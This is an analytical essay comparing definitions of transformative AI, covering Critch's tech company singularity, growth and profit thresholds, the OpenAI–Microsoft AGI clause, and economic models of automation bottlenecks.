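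One commenter doubted that outsiders could influence such companies, because technology companies are "much, much better at steering you than you are at steering them". The commenter added that governments already regard AI as critical to national security, so technology companies are not the peaceful, technocratic bodies that many of their engineers think they are. The person who replied broadly accepted the point about steering. The point is especially strong for a company that could lead any industry, since it could presumably lead lobbying and public relations too. Critch wanted scientists, regulators, investors and the public to press companies towards controllable products both before and during the transition, but if the commenter is right, most of that pressure has to come before it.

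### Buying coal companies, and which industries count

Another commenter asked whether it would count if Alphabet, Google's parent company, became a world leader in coal by spending 99% of its resources on buying coal companies. The commenter also asked whether it would count if Alphabet instead hired all those companies' employees and bought the equipment they needed.

Critch agreed that the question was important, but his answer, which concerned the meaning of choice and effort, didn't settle whether a purchase counts. If purchases count, a company may need no new technology to become fully general. If it can raise $500 billion, and the leading company in almost every industry would sell for less, it could become a world leader in nearly any industry by buying the leading company, provided the deal closed within the year. Excluding takeovers would not solve the problem, because every company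 that enters a new industry hires experienced people and buys equipment, and it isn't obvious how much of this would amount to a takeover.

The commenter also asked what distinguishes a technology company from any other. Critch replied that the distinction makes no difference to his definition or predictions, because only companies that people already call technology companies have a reasonable chance of meeting the other conditions. That is convincing unless takeovers count, in which case a sovereign wealth fund or a large investment firm might meet all the other conditions, and only the word "technology" would exclude it.

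A third commenter asked whether the industries are fixed or whether a fully general company must also be able to copy whatever other fully general companies produce. Critch said he meant industrial capabilities as of 2022. Otherwise the definition could become circular. If two companies were close to the threshold, each would have to match the other's newest products, so whether one qualified would depend on whether the other did. He admitted that 2022 is a bit arbitrary but thought 2010 would give much the same definition.

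However, fixing the year conflicts with the term "world-leader". A company that in 2035 could do everything the best chipmaker did in 2022 would meet the 2022 standard, but it would probably be far behind the best chipmaker of 2035 and win few customers. Fixing only the list of industries, and comparing the company with competitors of its own time, would keep the ordinary meaning of leadership, but Critch's reply refers to capabilities and not just to a list.

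### The mining objection

The most substantial objection comes from a commenter who broadly agreed with the post but thought it described the wrong event. The commenter compares two general technology companies. Company A tries to become a world leader in mining, while Company B sells research, coordination and other "cognitive services" to existing mining companies. The commenter expects B and its customers to be more competitive than A, especially over a single year, because a good mining company has to know how to deal with slow institutions, for example when negotiating a permit with a government, and that is not a typical software problem. Technology companies would therefore make up a larger share of the economy by absorbing the profits of other industries, without leading those industries themselves. No reply from Critch appears in the thread.

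Part of this objection predicts what companies will choose to do, which doesn't affect whether they meet the definition. If company B could lead the mining industry but earns more by selling services, it is already fully general. The objection succeeds only if B could not lead the industry within a year even if it tried, and permits give a good reason to think it couldn't. A lack of negotiating skill may not be much of an obstacle, since B can hire negotiators and AI may become good at negotiation. But if the law requires a two-year environmental review, better arguments won't shorten it, and the permit is a bottleneck task, one that nobody can skip and machines do not speed up.

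Hospitals, banks, airlines, power companies and drug makers depend on licences or official approval, as mining does. Critch could answer that "essentially any" leaves room for mining as an exception, but if all these industries were exceptions, the definition would no longer describe a company that can lead nearly any industry.

A better answer is that the company could buy a mining company that already has permits, deposits and people who know the officials in Ruritania, then spend the rest of the year improving the business with AI. The mining objection therefore depends heavily on whether takeovers count, which Critch left open in the question about coal. If they do, permits are a much smaller obstacle, though a government may have to approve the sale. If they don't, the objection is very strong, and a company could transform most of the world's industries without ever becoming fully general.

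The commenter's own prediction that technology companies will absorb the profits is less secure. Suppose a mining company earns $10 billion a year and an AI company's services would raise this to $16 billion. The mining company would pay up to $6 billion a year for them. If the services cost the AI company $1 billion to provide, the fee will be between $1 billion and $6 billion. When several AI companies offer equally good services, competition pushes the fee towards $1 billion and the mining company keeps most of the gain. A single supplier might charge $5 billion and make a profit of $4 billion. With twenty such customers, each in a different industry, it would make $80 billion a year without leading any industry but its own.

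Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, applies the established economic point that companies controlling the assets needed to bring a technology to market, such as factories or distribution networks, may capture some of the profits from it. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces, and distribution fees were about 16% of those sales. Peterson also describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments for making proteins, which the biotechnology company Ginkgo tested in its automated laboratory. The partners reported a 40% reduction in production costs for one protein system. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, and the companies have not disclosed whether OpenAI receives any of the income. A mining company with permits and a good deposit is in a position much like Ginkgo's.

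Some AI companies may prefer to be company A. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually*, a forum post from 2026, says they may keep their models to themselves and profit by using them, either through partnerships or in their own businesses. It suggests quantitative trading and pharmaceuticals as candidates. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* notes that Anthropic already competes with some of its business customers in legal and financial services. But trading and legal software require no mines and relatively little industrial equipment, so success there would do little to answer the objection.

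### No test of cost or staffing

Unlike the definition of HLMI, Critch's definition has no cost test, so a company that could lead an industry only by spending $300 billion to earn $5 billion a year would qualify. Alphabet's coal purchase might well be such a case. Requiring the new business to earn a normal return on the money spent would exclude such cases without ruling out takeovers, because a company that pays full price for a coal producer makes a good return only if it can run the business better than the previous owners did.

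The definition also sets no limit on human staff. One fully general company might lead a new industry with 200 employees and many AI agents, while another might have to hire 200,000 people. The first would threaten jobs throughout the industry and the second would create them, so we can't infer much about wages or employment from a tech company singularity. This matters less for Critch's purpose, since he was interested in which organisations would be able to act, and both companies could support or oppose regulation equally well.

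To turn the idea into a question with a definite answer, a forecaster would have to add numerical thresholds, such as the ability to reach the top three by revenue in at least 45 of 50 listed industries. Even then, nobody could observe the answer directly. A company that entered three unrelated industries and led each within a year would be good evidence, but it would probably have chosen the three that suited it best.

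### Later use of the term, and related ideas

The term is not widely used. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a forum post comparing possible events to forecast, mentions it once, in a list of "particular visions of AI". The same post suggests that a good threshold might depend only on the AI's capabilities. The tech company singularity does poorly by that standard, because whether a company could lead an industry also depends on its rivals, its money and the law.

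Economists have developed a similar idea without using the term. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask why one big firm doesn't produce everything. The traditional answers involve the difficulty of coordinating people, who communicate slowly, may avoid work and cannot easily pass on what they know. AI agents may have fewer of these problems. Hadfield and Koh argue that agents could lead firms into new industries, because what agents learn in one field may carry over to others and easier coordination may let a firm maintain many different capabilities. They expect that the economy could then change suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones, each spanning a vast range of industries. They add that large firms need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers.

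The suddenness comes from a model of internet conglomerates in *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2020). Firms in the model hold scarce capabilities that make them competitive in various markets. They can merge, split or acquire new capabilities, and the industry is stable when none of these moves is profitable. As markets come to value more of the same capabilities, the upper and lower limits on the size of the largest firm jump. As a much simpler example of a gradual change with a sudden effect, suppose each of fifty possible mergers would bring in $8 million a year but cost $10 million in extra coordination. If the coordination cost falls slowly, no firms merge until it drops below $8 million, when all fifty mergers become worthwhile at once. Critch called his transition a phase change but gave no such mechanism.

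Cheaper coordination can also make firms smaller. *Going Headless?* (2026) considers companies that sell complete AI products for fields such as law and accounting. Customers used to buy these bundles because combining components from separate suppliers was too much trouble. AI agents can now do much of that work, so customers are less willing to pay for the parts an agent can easily assemble. Whether AI favours giant firms depends on where it lowers coordination costs more, inside firms or between them. In mining, cheaper coordination between firms would favour company B, because a mining company could easily combine its own permits and staff with outside AI services.

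The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further than the economists in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he presents as loose speculation with a 25% chance of being roughly right. He assumes that AGI already exists, so his scenario belongs to Critch's after-AGI branch. AI does all the work in his imagined company, including management. The company can copy its best engineer, or a whole team that has worked well together, and set the copies to work on a thousand projects. Patel asks why such a company would pay another firm's markup when it could replicate that firm internally, and whether the first such company would take over the entire economy.

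Patel thinks firms will probably become much larger, but he doesn't think a single giant is inevitable. A company can plan internally very efficiently and still be wrong about what customers want. Profits and losses in a competitive market correct such mistakes, and a company that grew too large could lose touch with that feedback. He also expects industry-specific knowledge and data to protect established firms once skilled labor is easy to copy. General Motors could hire any number of Tesla engineers and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving data used to train it. An AI company that wanted to lead the car industry within a year would have the same problem unless it bought Tesla.

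## Definitions by economic growth and by profit

Some definitions of advanced AI are based on results rather than on what machines or companies could do. Under a growth definition, AI is transformative once it makes the whole economy grow much faster, regardless of which tasks it has taken over or who owns it. Under a profit definition, AI reaches the threshold when it earns, or could earn, a set sum for its developer.

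### A change as large as the industrial revolution

Growth definitions derive from Karnofsky's comparison of transformative AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which sets no numerical threshold. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people misunderstood the definition, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history and found that the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

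Two of Karnofsky's more specific conditions don't mention jobs. AI would meet one if it could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop another technology that then drives a transition of this size. It would meet the other if an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drove the transition itself. A surveillance system that made a dictatorship permanent might cause such a transition while output grew at 2% a year, so a growth figure captures only part of what Karnofsky meant.

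Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define three grades of transformative AI in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. Every grade requires "practically irreversible" change, which no motivated group could undo. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and a widespread rise in productivity is one sign of it. Radically transformative AI changes the measures of human progress as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. AI as important as electricity would be transformative on their scale but not on Karnofsky's. AI qualifies for a grade by its potential to cause such changes, so it could qualify before anything has changed.

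In an earlier survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee instead define transformative AI as AI that transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. This is closer to the definition of HLMI, with a lower threshold, than to a definition based on growth rate. A forecast for "transformative AI" can be about jobs, output or the course of civilisation, depending on the forecaster's definition.

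### Thirty percent a year

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the best-known numerical version. Davidson calls growth explosive if gross world product, the total output of all countries, rises by more than 30% in a year. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that drives growth of roughly 20–30% a year, about ten times the present rate.

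At a constant growth rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size of the economy after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 times as large |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |

China's economy grew at almost 10% a year for four decades, but largely by adopting methods that richer countries already used. Nobody has invented new methods fast enough to keep the whole world growing at that rate.

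Economists now often use a much lower threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) requires AI to raise the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity rises when people produce more with the same workers and machines. If it normally grows by 1% a year, the threshold is 3–5%. Adding another percentage point for extra workers and machines gives output growth of 4–6% and a doubling time of 12 to 18 years, which is extraordinary for a rich country but far below explosive growth.

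Output can also grow quickly while total factor productivity hardly changes. This might happen if a country doubled its output in three years, growing about 26% a year, by building twice as many robots of an existing design, because the extra robots would account for the extra output.

The same economists also use the term for a capability. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe asking economists at a 2025 conference to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center" and work out the consequences. The phrase comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and means millions of systems that are at least as good as the brightest people in virtually all cognitive fields and 10 to 100 times faster. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) instead sets the threshold where production no longer needs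 human thought. Until then, AI is a tool, and the scarce human contribution limits how much it can add to output. Both approaches treat faster growth as a likely result, not as part of the definition, so economists can still ask whether it would happen.

### How growth could feed on itself

Davidson bases his case on economic growth over the last 10,000 years. Growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. For most of that time, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output then made people richer instead of increasing the population, and growth stopped accelerating.

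The ancient figures are very uncertain, as Davidson acknowledges, and most papers on long-run growth describe a single jump around the industrial revolution instead of a steady acceleration. But his argument doesn't depend entirely on that history, because standard models of modern growth give a similar result if machines can replace workers.

In a simple model of this kind, output equals *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3), where *A* is the level of technology, *K* the stock of machines and *L* the amount of labor. Doubling the machines alone raises output by only 26%, because there are too few people to run them. Doubling machines and labor together doubles output, and if technology doubles as well, output quadruples. Companies can use their earnings to buy machines and pay for research, but an economy cannot increase its population by spending more.

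If robots can do any job for less than a person, it can buy labor too. Suppose robots do all the work, and every $1 million of robots produces $500,000 of output a year. Their owners spend 40% of that output on new robots, and 5% of the robots wear out each year. The number of robots, and output with it, then grows by

0.4 × 50% − 5% = 15% a year,

without any new technology. If research doubles what $1 million of robots can produce, growth rises to 0.4 × 100% − 5% = 35%. A larger economy can also run more AI researchers, whose discoveries raise the rate again. Building robots makes growth fast, and research makes it accelerate.

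Davidson's models account for an obvious objection, that ideas are getting harder to find. Over the past 80 years, the number of researchers has grown exponentially, while income per person has grown at only a constant rate. With realistic values, the number of AI researchers in the models grows quickly enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty, but only if AI can replace human researchers and not just assist them.

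Partial automation has a much smaller effect on growth. In a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which Davidson discusses, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily. Growth stays high only if companies keep automating the remaining tasks, so even a large wave of office automation could leave the economy larger but growing no faster than before.

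*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates, from how fast people now build factories and robots, that physical output could double every few years or even months once AI replaces human guidance and robots replace manual labour. Bottleneck tasks might prevent this, and Davidson himself puts the probability that robots able to do every job would bring explosive growth at only "> 1/3". The case for the mechanism is strong enough to take 30% growth seriously, but not to assume that HLMI would automatically produce it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the models and calls their results "radically assumption-sensitive". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares scenarios ranging from an extra 0.12 percentage points of growth a year to growth of 18%.

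### What a growth figure can and cannot detect

Statistical agencies already measure output, so a definition based on economic growth doesn't require anyone to list every task, as a strict test of HLMI would, or guess what a company could do if its board voted for it. A growth rate also reflects everything that decides whether AI is useful, including its price, its reliability and people's willingness to use it. Checking whether the world economy has doubled in under three years doesn't rely on companies' claims about their models, which can be exaggerated.

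However, the growth figure doesn't identify the cause. A country that lost a quarter of its output in a war and regained it within a year would grow by 33%. Cotra's definition deals with this by requiring AI to drive the growth, but economists would then have to estimate how much of the growth AI caused. They could easily disagree about this if growth rose from 3% to 6%, but would have much less to argue about if it reached 30%.

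A more serious objection is that growth would cross the threshold late. Suppose growth rises in equal steps from 3% to 30% over ten years. By the start of the first year of 30% growth, the economy would be almost four times its original size, and most of the upheaval in jobs and politics would probably have begun years earlier. Growth could also stay ordinary until a disaster. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, expects growth of about 5% a year until AI kills everyone.

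One answer is to watch for a lower growth threshold first. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a "slow" takeoff, a relatively gradual transition to very powerful AI, as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so a slow takeoff would give a visible warning. But nobody knows in advance whether the takeoff will be slow, so growth is more useful for describing how large a change was, or for making a forecast that someone can check later, than as a warning.

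Output statistics also miss gains that nobody pays for. If someone who used to pay a lawyer $200 for a letter now gets an equally good one from a free chatbot, measured output falls by $200 even though they are better off. Agrawal and colleagues cite the economists Coyle and Poquiz, who argue that current statistics systematically miss free digital goods and improvements in personalised services.

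Undercounting growth is a much bigger problem for the productivity threshold than for the economic growth threshold. To record 30% growth as 3%, statisticians would have to miss 27 percentage points in one year, which is hard to believe. But if productivity grew by 3% a year and they missed half of that, they would record 1.5%, and economists would conclude that AI wasn't transformative.

Growth also depends on adoption. If regulators ban AI doctors, a system better than any physician adds little to output. A definition based on growth therefore suits research on wages or tax revenue, which an unused system doesn't affect, but not research on misuse, because a system could be dangerous without being widely adopted.

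### The $100 billion definition

OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, used a profit definition of AGI in their agreement. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies" to it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Two companies could spend years in court over what counts as "most", though the wording may be good enough for a mission statement.

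Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes a December 2024 report by the news site The Information. It reported that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The report relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors. The public statements Willison quotes don't mention the figure.

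This otherwise strange definition, tied to investors' profits, protected Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, and the profit threshold kept OpenAI from declaring AGI before the investment had paid off, however intelligent its systems were.

The companies revised the arrangement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would last until AGI, and that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged but did not disclose it.

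Since 27 April 2026, the companies' published terms no longer depend on AGI. OpenAI (2026) states that Microsoft has a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that Microsoft had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause.

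### Profit as a measure of capability

Profit is far easier to verify than whether machines outperform people at most work. Profit also reflects costs, which the definition of the tech company singularity leaves out. A system that does excellent work makes no profit if it costs more to run than customers will pay.

The reported wording required only that OpenAI's systems be able to generate $100 billion. If OpenAI had earned $15 billion and predicted another $85 billion from systems it had already built, accountants could have confirmed only the first figure, because the second would have depended on future prices, competitors and demand. Requiring the company to have earned all the money would remove that uncertainty, but the company would then meet the definition only years after its systems became capable of earning it.

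The $100 billion is also a cumulative total with no time limit. A company that earned $5 billion a year from a moderately useful product would reach it in 20 years without improving the product. A company with far better systems might report losses because it spent everything on training the next model. Requiring $100 billion within one year would at least exclude the first company.

Profit also depends on competition, which pushes prices towards the cost of providing the service. A system that earned $100 billion a year for a company with no rivals might earn very little once three rivals released equally capable systems, even though more people would probably be using AI. Agrawal and colleagues summarise work by Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, who find that high fixed costs and advantages in data push the AI industry towards concentration. If they are right, large AI profits may partly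 result from how few companies can compete.

The profit definition can still make sense as a contract term, since profit from market power repays an investor just as well as profit from better technology. But this also makes profit a poor measure of how close AI is to doing human work. It is a worse measure than growth, because output also includes the gains to a company's customers, at least when those gains lead to more production.

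### The US economy in late 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate, which Axios reported in November. At that pace the economy would double in about 16 years. This is fast for a rich country, but it is only one quarter, and explosive growth would be seven times faster. Axios attributes the upward revision partly to business investment in the AI build-out. Building a data center adds to output before its AI has done any useful work, so some of this growth reflects what companies expect from AI rather than what it has achieved.

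Productivity data show less sign of a change. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports a year-on-year increase in output per hour that is at the low end of the range for the past two years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use total factor productivity, which, unlike output per hour, doesn't rise just because workers get more equipment. But a several-fold rise in total factor productivity growth would very probably have shown up in output per hour too.

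The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, looks more dramatic. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). We can't tell from an early fall in the labor share which kind of AI is causing it, or whether AI is the main cause. We would expect the labor share to fall if machines were replacing workers, but in the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the share of income going to AI rises at first even when AI remains a tool, and later falls back.

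About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). But in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of the companies surveyed reported any effect on operating profit from AI, a share no higher than before.

These figures show that explosive growth hasn't begun in the United States. They are much weaker evidence about HLMI, which depends on what machines could do, not on what businesses have bought. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites research by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson on a "productivity J-curve". Companies adopting a major new technology first spend heavily on retraining and reorganising. The statistics mostly don't count this spending as investment, and the measured gains come later. Weak productivity growth could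 therefore mean that AI isn't very useful, or that companies are still learning to use it.

Davidson argued in 2021 that explosive growth was unlikely to come within about 20 years, partly because economic data showed no sign of it. This reasoning makes sense if machines take over work gradually, because some industries should then speed up well before the whole economy does. The lack of such signs is weaker evidence against HLMI arriving soon, since a lab could build machines able to do every task before any industry had reorganised around them. Strong growth would be just as hard to interpret, because a data center construction boom can raise output for several years even if the machines inside never become able to do most jobs.

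## Whether one threshold can be reached without the others

HLMI, the tech company singularity and the other definitions each set different conditions. The first two can sound like the same event because both involve AI that can do nearly anything.

| Test | Unit | Scope | Threshold | Cost | Human help | Feasibility or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Task | All work | Every task, better than human workers | Below that of workers | None | Feasibility |
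| FAOL | Occupation | All occupations | Every occupation, better than human workers | Below that of workers | None | Feasibility |
| LEAP's AGI | Task within each occupation | Non-physical tasks in primarily non-physical occupations | At least 90% of tasks in every such occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times that of workers | Unstated | On sale, though not necessarily in use |
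| Tech company singularity | Company | Essentially any industry | World leader about a year after choosing to be | No limit | No limit | Feasibility |
| Growth test | World economy | All measured output | Growth above 30% in a year | No separate limit | No limit | Adoption |
| Profit test | Developer | Anything its AI systems can sell | About $100 billion in total | Deducted from profit | No limit | Ability to earn the money, which depends on adoption |

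The growth test comes from Davidson, and the profit test comes from the reported wording of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Only HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) rule out human help, and the tech company singularity is the only test that depends on how a company compares with its competitors. Because of these differences, either HLMI or the tech company singularity could come first.

### A general company without HLMI

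A company can outdo every competitor while its machines still can't do some of the work. Let machines do a share *s* of the work in an industry, *k* times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at their old speed. Each unit of output then takes

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

of the time it used to take. If machines do 90% of the work 100 times faster, the total is 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, so the company is about 9 times as productive while people still do a tenth of the work. If machines do 99% of it, the company is about 50 times as productive.

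The work left to people soon limits productivity. In the 90% case, people do a tenth of the work, but it takes up 92% of the time. Increasing the machines' speed from 100 to 1,000 times that of people would raise productivity only from 9.2 to 9.9 times the old level, and no speed could raise it past 10. Automating 91% of the work, with machines still 100 times faster than people, would help slightly more, raising productivity to 10.1 times the old level.

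A company in this position could still match a competitor with 100,000 employees by hiring about 10,000 people. It would have a good chance of leading the industry, even if its machines were very bad at the remaining tenth of the work and HLMI was decades away.

This calculation covers only one industry, but Critch's definition covers essentially all of them. In hairdressing, machines might take over only the bookings and the accounts. If those are a fifth of the work, a hairdressing company becomes about 1.25 times as productive, which would not make a newcomer the world leader within a year. A general company therefore needs machines that do a large share of the work in almost every industry, or some other advantage in the industries where they don't. Its competitors must also be unable to buy the same machines.

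### HLMI without a general company

If every company can rent machines that do all tasks better and more cheaply than people, HLMI exists but no company has gained a lead. A technology company entering the shipping industry would have the same machine captains, brokers and engineers as the established shipping lines, but the shipping lines would already have ships.

HLMI comes close to implying a tech company singularity if a company only has to match the industry of 2022, the benchmark Critch gave in the comments on *Tech company singularities*. Dozens of companies with HLMI might be able to match the best shipping line of 2022, and all of them would then be fully general, even though none could overtake the others. HLMI does not come close to implying a singularity if a "world-leader" has to beat the competitors of its own time.

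Machines could also meet the definition of HLMI without meeting Critch's one-year limit, because HLMI requires them to be better than people at every task, but not to finish any project by a particular date. A robot that lays foundations better than any builder still has to wait for the concrete to set. If a chip factory takes three years to build and machines cut that to 18 months, a newcomer to chipmaking still misses the deadline unless it buys an existing factory. Getting land and licences can also cause delays.

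HLMI also doesn't depend on how many machines there are. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated that all the computing hardware then in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labor force. The world has more hardware now, but a lab could still show that machines can do every task without having enough chips to staff even one large industry.

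Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) defines AGI as knowing how to turn computing power into every kind of work, however much computing power that takes. AGI in this sense could come long before HLMI, which has to be cheaper than workers. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is plentiful, companies automate each kind of work as soon as someone discovers how. If it is scarce, they know how to automate the work long before doing so is worth the computing power. Scarcity also makes a general company harder to build, unless one company owns most of the chips.

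### How a few remaining tasks can hold back an economy

AI researchers often expect far faster growth than economists do. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes this difference largely to economists' belief in bottlenecks. If the economists are right, machines could do nearly everything without economic growth reaching its threshold.

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy while slow-improving ones grow, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. For example, an economy might have 100 workers, each able to make one chair or provide one care visit a day, and customers who want equal numbers of both. Fifty workers make chairs and fifty provide care. If machines start making chairs for nothing and the chairmakers retrain as carers, the economy produces 100 chairs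 and 100 visits a day, twice as much as before. After that, better chair machines add nothing, and the economy grows only as fast as carers become more productive. Customers spend all their money on care.

In one version of the model in Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the share that people do shrinks towards zero. Growth nonetheless settles at a steady rate, and workers keep earning about two thirds of all income, because the machines' products become so cheap that spending moves to whatever people still make.

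The results of such models depend on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When substitution is hard, total output depends mostly on whatever is scarcest. For example, a hospital with unlimited diagnoses but the same number of nurses can't treat many more patients. Economists measure ease of substitution with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5 and one kind of work becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, people use only about 5% more of it relative to the other, so its share of spending falls. If σ is above 1, its share rises.

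Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the scarce tasks "weak links". They ask what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of total spending, while the output of every other task stays the same. For σ below 1, total output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of the US economy. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. If cognitive work accounts for a third of output, as Jones and Tonetti assume, automating all of it would raise output by less than a fifth at their preferred σ of 0.3.

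| Share of spending on tasks that machines do without limit | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

The last rows show how sensitive the result is to σ. Depending on its value, automating 90% of the economy could bring a moderate boost or a complete transformation, and economists have had no chance to measure σ under such conditions.

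These are one-off gains. For long-run growth, Jones and Tonetti compare an economy in which machines eventually do everything with one in which 3% of tasks always need people. Growth explodes in the first and ends up at about 0.5% a year in the second, the rate at which they assume people improve. Yet if automation continues at its historical pace, the two economies look alike for the next 75 years, with growth of only 2.5% in 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must still do some essential tasks.

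Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of US productivity growth in private business since 1950 would have been lost if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. This suggests that automating new tasks matters more than improving machines on old ones, which agrees with the calculation for a single company. The figure is rough, because they asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks companies had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the estimated loss is still 57%.

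Restrepo accepts that some tasks are bottlenecks but expects machines to take over all of them. He calls work "bottleneck" if growth can't continue without more of it, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure, and "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing without more of it. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and academic economics. Once machines can do every bottleneck task, people and computers no longer limit each other, because a person's work adds to output only what the equivalent computing power would add. Growth then depends on computing power. If AI also does the science, output grows at

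*g* × (1 + 1/β),

where *g* is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With *g* at 20% a year and β at 2, output would grow by 30% a year, right at the threshold of the growth test. Growth would be fast but steady, with no explosion unless computing power itself grew faster and faster.

Wages in this economy settle at or below the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. HLMI requires machines to work more cheaply than people. At current wages, they would never meet that requirement for at least some of the work people still do, even though nearly all income would go to the owners of computers.

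### The reply that bottlenecks give way

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that bottlenecks don't rule out explosive growth. Their main reason is that AI able to replace workers broadly would do the bottleneck tasks too, and that the economy could then build more workers, as in the feedback loop behind Davidson's case. But they also consider an economy in which people keep a fraction *f* of the tasks. In the notation above, they find that output rises by a factor of

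(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ)).

With a tenth of tasks left to people and σ at 0.5, output rises 100-fold under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula but only 10-fold under Jones and Tonetti's. Both formulas come from the same kind of model, but they treat displaced workers differently. Jones and Tonetti's formula leaves the output of the remaining tasks unchanged, while Erdil and Besiroglu's moves all the displaced workers and equipment into those tasks, so each task gets ten times as much of both. Even with no substitution between tasks, output would then rise by a factor of 1/*f*, or 10-fold, just as it doubled when the chairmakers became carers.

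Neither assumption is realistic for the first few years. Some lawyers can become care workers, but retraining takes time. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the difficulty of changing occupations. In its extreme scenario for the United States, nearly one in five workers in cognitive occupations is unemployed in 2030, while wages in other occupations are 34% higher than they would have been without AI. Jones and Tonetti's formula is therefore probably more accurate at first, with Erdil and Besiroglu's becoming more accurate as people retrain.

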